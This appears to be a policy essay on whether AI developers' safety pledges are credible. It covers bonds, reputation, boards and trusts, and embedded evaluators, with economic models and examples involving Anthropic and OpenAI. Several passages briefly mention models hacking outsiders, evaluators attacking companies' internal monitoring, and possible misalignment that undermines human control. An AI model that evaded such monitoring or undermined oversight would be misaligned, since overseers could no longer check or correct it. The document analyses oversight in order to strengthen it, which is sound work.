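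Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to Mowshowitz. Losing customers who account for about 6% of one quarter's revenue would cost it $1 billion in sales. If it could cut its costs in proportion, it would have to lose about 54% of that revenue to be $1 billion worse off. Its computing commitments are hard to reduce quickly, so the true figure is probably between 6% and 54%.

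Customers might not leave, though. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments of general-purpose models, so a dissatisfied customer has few alternatives, and those may have weaker safeguards. Customers will also mainly demand protection from harm to themselves. A bank would want a warranty that the model won't leak its data, but it has little commercial reason to demand one that the model won't help people develop biological weapons.

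### Shorter pledges and earlier spending

A developer could apply Coase's idea of a less durable product by making short pledges and renewing them often. Suppose its early benefit of 10 comes in ten instalments of 1, one for each half-yearly pledge. If it breaks a pledge after three instalments, it loses the other seven. Its total loss is then 21 instead of 14, and the shortfall is only 3.

But the developer could also let the pledge expire. It would then lose the seven remaining instalments and bear its six units of harm, but its reputation would stay largely intact. The total of 13 is well below the 24 it would lose by renewing and keeping the pledge. Short pledges are therefore easier to believe and give people warning of a retreat, but they offer little protection against a danger that will last for years.

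Spending on safeguards in advance, by contrast, lowers the cost of keeping the promise. In the example, a pause of eleven weeks costs 22 and the safeguards cost 2. Suppose the developer does half of the work before the model is ready, and this also halves the pause. Keeping the promise then costs another 1 for safeguards and 11 for delay, and this total of 12 is less than the 14 the developer would lose by breaking it. So $100 million spent early can achieve as much as a $1 billion bond, without requiring an arbitrator.

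A developer can spend money early on the safeguards it has pledged, as Anthropic did with its ASL-3 safeguards, which were ready in time for Claude Opus 4. This works only if the developer knows what to build. Early spending does not help with safeguards that nobody has invented, or with security that depends on a government.

### Why no company can pay for a catastrophe

In 2025 Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability, about the most commercial insurers could cover for one company, might bankrupt several AI start-ups, perhaps including Anthropic. By October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. The largest developers can now pay for accidents that would have ruined them a year earlier, but a catastrophe could cost far more. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone, and AI developers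 warn that their models could help someone start a pandemic.

| Source of money | Amount | Share of a $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed AI catastrophe bonds, at first | Up to $0.5 billion | 0.005% |
| Commercial insurance for one company | About $20 billion | 0.2% |
| Anthropic's money on hand | $131 billion | 1.3% |
| Market value of a $1 trillion developer | $1 trillion | 10% |
| Surplus of all American property and casualty insurers | $1.1 trillion | 11% |

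If dropping a safeguard raised the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the expected harm would rise by $10 billion. If the catastrophe wiped out a developer worth $1 trillion, its shareholders' expected loss would rise by $1 billion. Anthropic could reach that market value when it lists its shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). In this example h, the developer's share of the expected harm, could not exceed 10%. Larger damages awards would not raise this limit, and neither would the strict liability for catastrophic harm proposed in a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026).

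EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors of losses that could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to pay compensation or receive it.

A proposal in Lawfare and on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make more money available by holding frontier developers jointly responsible for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay. The developer that caused the disaster would lose no more than it would otherwise, but its rivals would have a reason to stop it from breaking its pledge.

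Governments could cover what remains. In American nuclear power, insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the industry together pays up to about $13 billion more, and the state is responsible for the rest. A similar scheme for AI would compensate victims, but a state guarantee could also encourage carelessness. Trout and colleagues point out that the state already offers an implicit guarantee, because it cannot credibly say in advance that it won't help after a disaster. The government that says it will never build flood defences has the same problem. An explicit scheme would at least let the state demand premiums and security standards in return.

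A posted bond avoids much of this difficulty because it only has to outweigh the developer's gain from breaking its promise, however large the catastrophe. In the example, a $1 billion bond is enough. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. But a company that broke a promise would keep its cash reserve, whereas it would forfeit a bond. A bond still fails if the gain from breaking the promise outweighs the largest bond the company can afford, as it might if the company expected to lose the whole race by pausing.

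## Reputation as a reason to keep a pledge

A developer that has posted no bond still loses something if people stop trusting it. This loss is R in the keep-or-break condition, and it was 8, or $800 million, in the invented example. R's actual size depends on what the developer expects to gain from trust in later years and on whether the people it lets down do anything about it.

### What future trust is worth

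Suppose that being trusted earns a developer an extra V every year, because it hires more easily and keeps its customers longer. The developer values next year's money at δ times this year's, where δ is less than 1. If breaking a pledge costs it V in every later year, its total loss is

Vδ + Vδ² + Vδ³ + … = Vδ/(1 − δ).

Leaving aside legal penalties and the developer's own share of the harm, keeping the pledge pays if

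C ≤ Vδ/(1 − δ).

In the example, keeping the promise costs 24. With δ = 0.9, losing trust for good costs nine times V, so V must be at least 2.7, or $270 million a year. If there is also a 30% chance each year that the relationship ends for some other reason, such as the company failing, the weight on next year falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and V must be at least 14.1, or $1.41 billion a year.

| What the developer expects | Loss from a breach | V needed |
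|---|---|---|
| Trust matters indefinitely | 9.0V | 2.7 |
| Trust matters for three more years | 2.4V | 9.8 |
| People forgive a breach after two years | 1.7V | 14.0 |
| 30% chance each year that the relationship ends | 1.7V | 14.1 |
| Trust matters for one more year | 0.9V | 26.7 |

If the developer also bears harm worth 6, as in the example, its reputation has to cover only 18, and every figure in the last column falls by a quarter. People who trust a company again two years after a breach give it about as little reason to keep its pledge as people who may disappear in any given year.

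### When one moment decides everything

Reputation gives a developer the least reason to keep a pledge when it expects a single decisive moment, such as the first company with self-improving AI pulling permanently ahead. The winner would no longer need anyone's trust, and the other companies might not survive long enough to benefit from being trusted. A developer would also lose the most by pausing then. It could keep every promise for years and still break the most important one, so a good record would be a poor guide to what it would do at that moment.

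If everyone knows when a developer will stop needing trust, its pledges lose credibility before that date. The developer has no reputation to protect by keeping its last promise, so no one trusts that promise. It then has no reputation to protect by keeping the promise before it, and so on back to the first. The same thing happens to Ausubel and Deneckere's monopolist when her sales must end. An uncertain date does less damage because the developer may still need trust for another year.

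Anthropic seems to expect something like a decisive moment. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve self-improving AI. Companies have legal reasons to list every threat in a prospectus, so this is imperfect evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

Better models may make reputation a weaker reason to keep a pledge, even without a race, because a developer that needs fewer researchers loses less when researchers stop trusting it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research.

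### Who could punish a broken pledge

| Group | What it can see | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Some internal tests and decisions | Some have resigned in public |
| Recruits | Published documents and what staff tell them | Little that outsiders can observe |
| Customers | The product and published reports | Bought more |
| Investors | The prospectus and public reports | One small investor asked Anthropic to delay its listing |
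| Lawmakers and officials | Public reports and the company's answers | Officials in five states asked for an explanation |

Staff see more of a developer's conduct than outsiders do. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported his complaint that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, among other things. It had removed the commitment to pause from that policy seven months earlier. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, a critic of the company who posts as So8res (2026), adds that Anthropic's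 chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that account almost immediately.

One resignation does a large company little harm, since it can hire a replacement. Staff would have far more influence if many threatened to leave together, but each would then risk a great deal of money. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and thinks Anthropic broke a promise, believes the senior employees who once vouched for its pause commitment are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars each. If they hold much of that in Anthropic shares, they would lose money by damaging the company.

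Contracts can also keep staff quiet. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critical post alleging that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed off only after critics attacked OpenAI for the same practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. These clauses discourage staff from criticising the company and also limit what recruits and lawmakers can learn, since staff are their main source of inside information.

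Investors have less reason to hold a company to its pledge. Some would gain if breaking it brought a product to market sooner, so their trust may depend on the company not pausing. In October 2026 New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic to postpone its stock market listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development (Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*). The city's stake was worth less than $10 million, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*. Anthropic opened talks with Levine within days (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO*, 2026) and listed its shares five weeks later. Public shareholders can sell, but they cannot outvote the founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration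 Statement* (2026).

Officials in five Democratic-led states also asked Anthropic to reconcile its warnings of catastrophe with its plans to go public (Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026)). Lawmakers can harm a developer more than most of the other groups can, but they often have to rely on the developer's own account. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration best explained incidents in which its models hacked outsiders, and later backed away from that explanation.

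### The impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier

People can punish a broken promise only if they agree that someone made it. In Anthropic's early years, many people believed that it would study powerful AI models but not push the frontier by being the first to build them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Ruben Bloom, who says employees told him in 2022 that "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier". They gave this as a reason to worry less that they worked for a company in the AI race. By early 2026 Anthropic's models were at the frontier, and its defenders said it had never promised otherwise.

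They may be right about the official position. Habryka concedes that most of the evidence is private and therefore ambiguous to outsiders. The philosopher Robert Long describes the idea as an impression that did not strictly follow from Anthropic's official stance, but that the company "gave off and benefited from". An informal assurance like this is useful to a developer because it attracts staff and goodwill but leaves no text for anyone to cite when the developer abandons it. Anthropic could easily have corrected the impression, and Mowshowitz, who had the same impression, saw no sign that anyone there had tried.

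Amodei now defends the opposite policy. In October 2026 he wrote that a responsible company influences the rest of the industry much more if it is at the frontier, and that this had been Anthropic's strategy for many years.

Bloom says that the case for trusting Anthropic then came to depend on the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that this case has now failed too, as people who expected competition to erode such commitments had predicted. The policy at least left a written record. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had publicly rebuked a critic who thought it unclear when the company would pause, and quoted the commitment to him. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When Hubinger predicted a substantial chance that the policy would one day force a pause, Habryka set up a prediction market on it. By April 2026, after the policy's revision,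 the market probability was about zero.

### What Anthropic lost after February 2026

Anthropic lost the trust of some people who follow AI safety closely. A commercial loss is much harder to find. Particle News reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it filed a confidential draft prospectus. Investors valued the company at $380 billion early in the year, and then at $965 billion. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 19 November Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest stock market listing ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

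These figures rule out a mass departure of customers or investors, but they do not prove that the revision cost nothing. Anthropic might have grown even faster with its old reputation, and its models improved during those months, which would have hidden any modest loss. In the example, a breach would have to cost $270 million a year for the promise to be worth keeping. That is only about 0.6% of $47 billion, so a loss large enough to justify keeping the promise could be too small for an outsider to detect.

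Three days after the revision, Anthropic was also in the news for refusing the Pentagon's terms. The refusal may have improved the opinion of people who thought worse of the company after the revision, so the two events' effects on its reputation are hard to separate.

### The statement of November 2026

The broadest public attack on Anthropic's reputation came on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build self-improving AI, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the signatories include both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The Nobel economist Oliver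 Hart also signed. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The statement says that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". That is only partly fair, because the company published a long explanation when it revised its policy, though its announcement avoided the word "pause". The Center for AI Safety also says Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, while Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed. Both could be true if the company took different positions on different bills.

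Amodei had answered many of these charges a month earlier, in reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin's list included the withdrawn pause commitment, computing deals worth $500 billion, and the remark, made after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Amodei defended the revised policy as necessary for flexibility and conceded that the company could have handled three other items better, including the "second place" remark and the letter to Congress. He then listed decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money: filtering biological content very strictly, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and holding back its Mythos model. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) puts the Mythos delay at four months.

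The listing set its record the day after the statement appeared. This was a poor test of the statement's effect on investors, because large investors would have made most of their decisions by then. The valuation was below the $2 trillion that Anthropic had mentioned in October, but many things could explain the difference. The statement may matter more to recruits, who will choose employers for years to come and may care what Judea Pearl or Lawrence Lessig thinks of a company.

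### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of the company accepting a penalty to keep a restriction. Anthropic had already relaxed its general ban on military work, but it wanted its contract to forbid using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused and declared that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on those two uses.

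The punishment was severe by the standards of government contracting. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon ended a $200 million contract, according to Fortune's *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm*, and named the company a supply-chain risk in early March. The government had previously used that label only for companies it linked to foreign adversaries, and some defence contractors dropped Claude in response, as Barbara Booth reported. In August a federal court largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

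The direct cost was modest, since the contract was worth about 1.4% of a year's revenue at the February rate. Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation left the vast majority of customers unaffected because it covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts. The indirect cost is unknown. Nolan reports that the prospectus warns of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and warns that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection.

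But Anthropic had to decide before it knew any of this. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had implied that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic, which would have cost it many of its largest customers. Its refusal is evidence that it will risk major losses for a principle. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would pause development, because refusing did not slow its research or let a rival overtake its models, and may even have won it customers who liked the stand.

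Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for the refusal and has more hope for stands that a lab takes immediately than for promises to take one later. This fits the theory of time inconsistency, since a stand taken today leaves the company no time to change its mind. The case is also a problem for anyone who relies on reputation to enforce safety pledges. Customers, investors and lawmakers did little to Anthropic when it withdrew its promise to pause, and the heaviest penalty it suffered in 2026 was for keeping a restriction.

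### Whether embarrassment is enough

Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's policy, thinks a modest reputational penalty can still achieve a good deal. If a company misses a public safety goal, it is embarrassed, its leaders are annoyed and the people responsible get worse performance reviews. He considers this a strong incentive as long as the goal is ambitious but achievable, just as a runner goes faster when chasing a personal best than when chasing the world record. His main example is Anthropic's protection against users who try to trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. That work required cooperation from teams across the company, many with other priorities, and he believes it would have fallen short without a declared goal. The urgency disappeared when the company turned to the next level of safeguards, which looked out of reach.

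The repeated-game condition supports Karnofsky up to a point. If the reputational penalty R is small, a developer will keep only promises with a small C, so it makes sense to choose goals that it can reach without much sacrifice. But this approach limits developers to promises that a weak penalty can enforce. Karnofsky does not expect any frontier company to pause for long because of a voluntary policy, so the threat of embarrassment is not enough when a model is dangerous enough to require a long pause.

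Critics such as Mowshowitz reply that outsiders learn little about a company from its restraint unless that restraint requires a sacrifice. As a hypothetical example, suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or insincere.

| What the developer does | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Revised chance that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps an easy promise | 95% | 90% | 51% |
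| Breaks an easy promise | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| Keeps an expensive promise | 60% | 10% | 86% |

Keeping an easy promise barely changes an observer's opinion, because almost any company would do it. Breaking one changes it more, which is why xAI's coding model did such damage to the company's credibility. The critics are therefore right that keeping easy promises is weak evidence, even if Karnofsky is right that easy goals improve safety. A company following his approach can do useful safety work every year without giving anyone much reason to believe it would stop development.

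The Mythos delay is the decision on Amodei's list that comes closest to the third row. Four months is much longer than OpenAI's pause over Astra, although holding back a release is less drastic than halting development. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on the list were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic's commitments if it ever pauses for an extended period at a serious cost to itself.

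## Giving boards, trusts and outside evaluators a say

Bonds, insurance and reputation change what a developer gains or loses by breaking its pledge. A developer can also delegate, either by handing the decision to someone with different aims or by letting an outsider check its work. Economists studied delegation as a remedy for the inflation problem that Kydland and Prescott described, and found that it has a drawback.

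### A central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposes appointing an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. People know her views, so they expect less inflation, and she has less reason to create it.

The drawback is that she also does less to help when a shock hits the economy. Suppose society wants unemployment one percentage point below its natural rate, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point. An unpredictable shock, ε, raises or lowers unemployment by two points with equal probability. Society's loss is the squared gap between unemployment and its target, plus the square of inflation. The banker minimises the same sum, except that she multiplies the inflation term by β. After seeing the shock, she chooses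 inflation of

x = 1/β + ε/(1 + β).

The first term is inflation that everyone expects, so it achieves nothing. The second is her useful response to the shock. A higher β reduces both.

| Banker's weight on inflation (β) | Average inflation | Swing in unemployment | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as society | 1 point | ±1 point | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 points | ±1.33 points | 3.47 |
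| Cares only about inflation | 0 | ±2 points | 5.00 |

Rogoff proves that the best central banker to appoint gives inflation more weight than society does, but not unlimited weight. Appointing a banker with twice society's aversion to inflation is better than not delegating, but appointing one who cares only about inflation is worse.

The same reasoning applies to the developer in the earlier example, which loses 24 by keeping its promise and 14 by breaking it. Suppose breaking it would also cause 54 units of harm to other people, and a trustee gives that harm a weight of w. She keeps the promise if 14 + 54w is at least 24, which requires a w of at least about 0.19. If new evidence shows that the threshold was badly chosen and the total harm would be 5 instead of 60, the loss from breaking the promise becomes 8.5 + 4.5w, and she insists on a wasteful pause only if w exceeds about 3.4. A trustee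 with ordinary concern for other people would decide sensibly in both cases.

Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation only moves the problem, because a government tempted to create inflation will also be tempted to overrule its central banker. Susanne Lohmann had proposed in 1992 that the government be able to overrule the banker, but only at some loss to itself. In her model, the banker gives way somewhat in extreme circumstances to avoid being overruled, which restores some of the flexibility lost by delegating. The credibility of an AI developer's commitment therefore depends in large part on who can remove the overseer and how much they would lose by doing so.

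### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors at first and a majority of the board over time.

This delegates power to the trustees only indirectly. They have no veto over the Responsible Scaling Policy and cannot order a pause, so they have to persuade the directors or replace them.

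The trust's early choices for the board included Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. They know how to run a large company, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they give safety much more weight than Anthropic's managers do. Rogoff's remedy works only if the appointee's priorities are publicly known to differ from those of the person she replaces.

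Stockholders could also weaken the trust. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority could change its powers without the trustees' agreement, and the majority required would increase as the trust gained power. If the founders' 50.1% of general votes also counts in a vote to override the trust, outside investors cannot reach a supermajority without the founders. That would protect the trust from investors who want faster releases, but less well from the founders, who would need only some investors to join them.

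### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had more direct power in November 2023. A nonprofit controlled the company, its directors chose their own successors, and investors had no vote. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive.

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Within five days the company agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

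The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor. A board that must either reverse its decision or keep a company without staff has much less power in practice than its bylaws give it. Wealthy employees with another job offer can in effect overrule it while risking little themselves.

The crisis was nevertheless a poor test of whether a board can enforce a safety pledge. The directors accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" and gave few details. The law firm WilmerHale, which later investigated for a new board, concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Staff might have accepted an order to delay one dangerous model more readily than they accepted Altman's dismissal, especially if the directors had shown them evidence of the danger. A long pause would be harder to impose,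 because it would threaten the value of everyone's shares.

### What the attorneys general required

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the new for-profit company and the sole right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's own directors still choose their successors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, allowed the restructuring on several conditions.

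On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards and stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair may observe the company's board but not sit on it. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance, such as removing these protections.

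On paper, this committee has a stronger power than Anthropic's trust, because it can block a particular model without replacing anyone. But the power to halt a release doesn't cover dangers that arise long before release, as they did during internal tests and training in the summer of 2026. The committee also oversees safety during development, and the foundation could replace directors who ignored it, but the committee's authority to stop training is less explicit.

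The foundation may also lack independence from the company. When the restructuring took effect, every foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Delaware gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on that board.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, assessed the foundation's oversight after the Hugging Face incident. In its view, the attorneys general meant the nonprofit to control decisions such as how quickly to resume training after a partial repair. It found early warning signs that the foundation was not exercising the oversight they had secured. The coalition is not neutral, and effective oversight could happen in private. But people outside OpenAI can't rely on a veto if they can't tell whether anyone is prepared to use it.

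### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators check what a company is doing and report on it, but they don't decide whether to release a model. They used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Tests of finished models also reveal little about whether a company's monitoring covers all the models it uses internally.

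In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work on these terms. A month later, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as "embedded assessors".

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
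|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and transcripts |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Publication | METR's own assessments, with no company veto | Two reports | One report, excluding results on internal-only models |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

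Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR may also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Apollo and Transluce may explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The limits on publishing prevent Apollo from spreading rumours, but an employee with a complaint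 about management may not want management to know about the conversation.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

The four assignments also differ in purpose. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and it can set its own priorities within the limits of its agreed access. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes Goodfire's work but thinks it looks much like a contractor's.

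He also concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's September promise, even if it plausibly satisfies the White House accord. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees about the access, writing in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it "is not comparable to" that of an employee. So within about two months, OpenAI had scaled back its promise to let outsiders check its safety work. It may still fulfil the original promise, since it and Transluce intend to arrange broader access in early 2027.

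### Who pays the evaluators and who can send them away

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, which provides only computing power, equipment and workspace. METR took no money from Anthropic for its assessment between August and October 2026 but used free tokens, the units in which companies charge for model use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is funded by donations and had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, according to METR's *Updates*. It therefore doesn't need to please Anthropic to pay its staff.

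But METR does need Anthropic's permission to continue. In September, before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thought METR was too small and too close to the company, and quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic answered part of this criticism by giving up its veto over publication, but it didn't give METR a right to stay. Expelling METR after an unfavourable report would look bad, but that penalty is again reputational.

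OpenAI can also limit its assessors without expelling them. It approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The pilots also end unless OpenAI renews them, which gives evaluators who hope for a renewal some reason to be lenient. A fixed term of several years, which the company could end only for stated causes, would reduce that pressure.

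### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before it received employee-like access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. That reason will weaken as the models become more capable.

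Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and was done under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication. To its credit, Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything.

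METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on a different part of an earlier report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Among other faults, it noted that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion too if further evidence had not appeared later.

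In November METR disagreed on a point more directly related to the pledges. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Karnofsky thought a company would be under pressure to make this kind of judgement in its own favour. METR has less reason to favour Anthropic, but its opinion doesn't bind the company.

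On the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable in a race, but the redactions mean readers have to take METR's word for much of its reasoning.

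Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "auditing" is premature because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so other researchers need to see the evidence to develop one. An accountant can check a company's books against established rules, whereas METR often has to work out what counts as an adequate case for safety while assessing one.

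Evaluators can still find specific faults, which a company can fix without agreeing with them on how dangerous its models are. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI in October.

### Finding a breach and stopping it

An evaluator who can only publish makes a breach more likely to be discovered, which raises the expected loss of reputation in the keep-or-break condition. Suppose the developer in the example loses 8 in reputation only if someone discovers the breach, and evaluators raise the probability of discovery from 40% to 90%. The developer also bears harm of 6 either way. Keeping the promise still costs 24.

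| What the developer loses on discovery | Cost of breaking, 40% discovery | Cost of breaking, 90% discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation worth 8 | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Reputation worth 8 and a $2 billion bond | 17.2 | 31.2 |

The evaluators change the developer's decision only when they are combined with a bond, and the bond wouldn't be enough without them. Giving evaluators access is therefore insufficient unless the developer also accepts a penalty.

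Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. METR has similar access but not similar authority, because a bank examiner reports to a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices. The nearest equivalent is in Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, under which Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and can take concerns to it directly. This lets people who may detect a problem report it to people who can stop a release. The agreement would work better if the committee had to publish its response, because outsiders could then tell whether it had overruled a warning or never considered it.

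Evaluators arguably should not also have the power to halt a model. If METR had that power, every doubtful finding would become a dispute over billions of dollars, and Anthropic's staff might talk to it less openly. METR might also hesitate to report weak evidence that deserved a closer look. But someone independent still needs the power to act on its findings.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

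One proposal would give that job to an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects their records and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A similar body for AI would set common safety standards and send its own inspectors to developers, so no company could choose its evaluators or decide when they leave.

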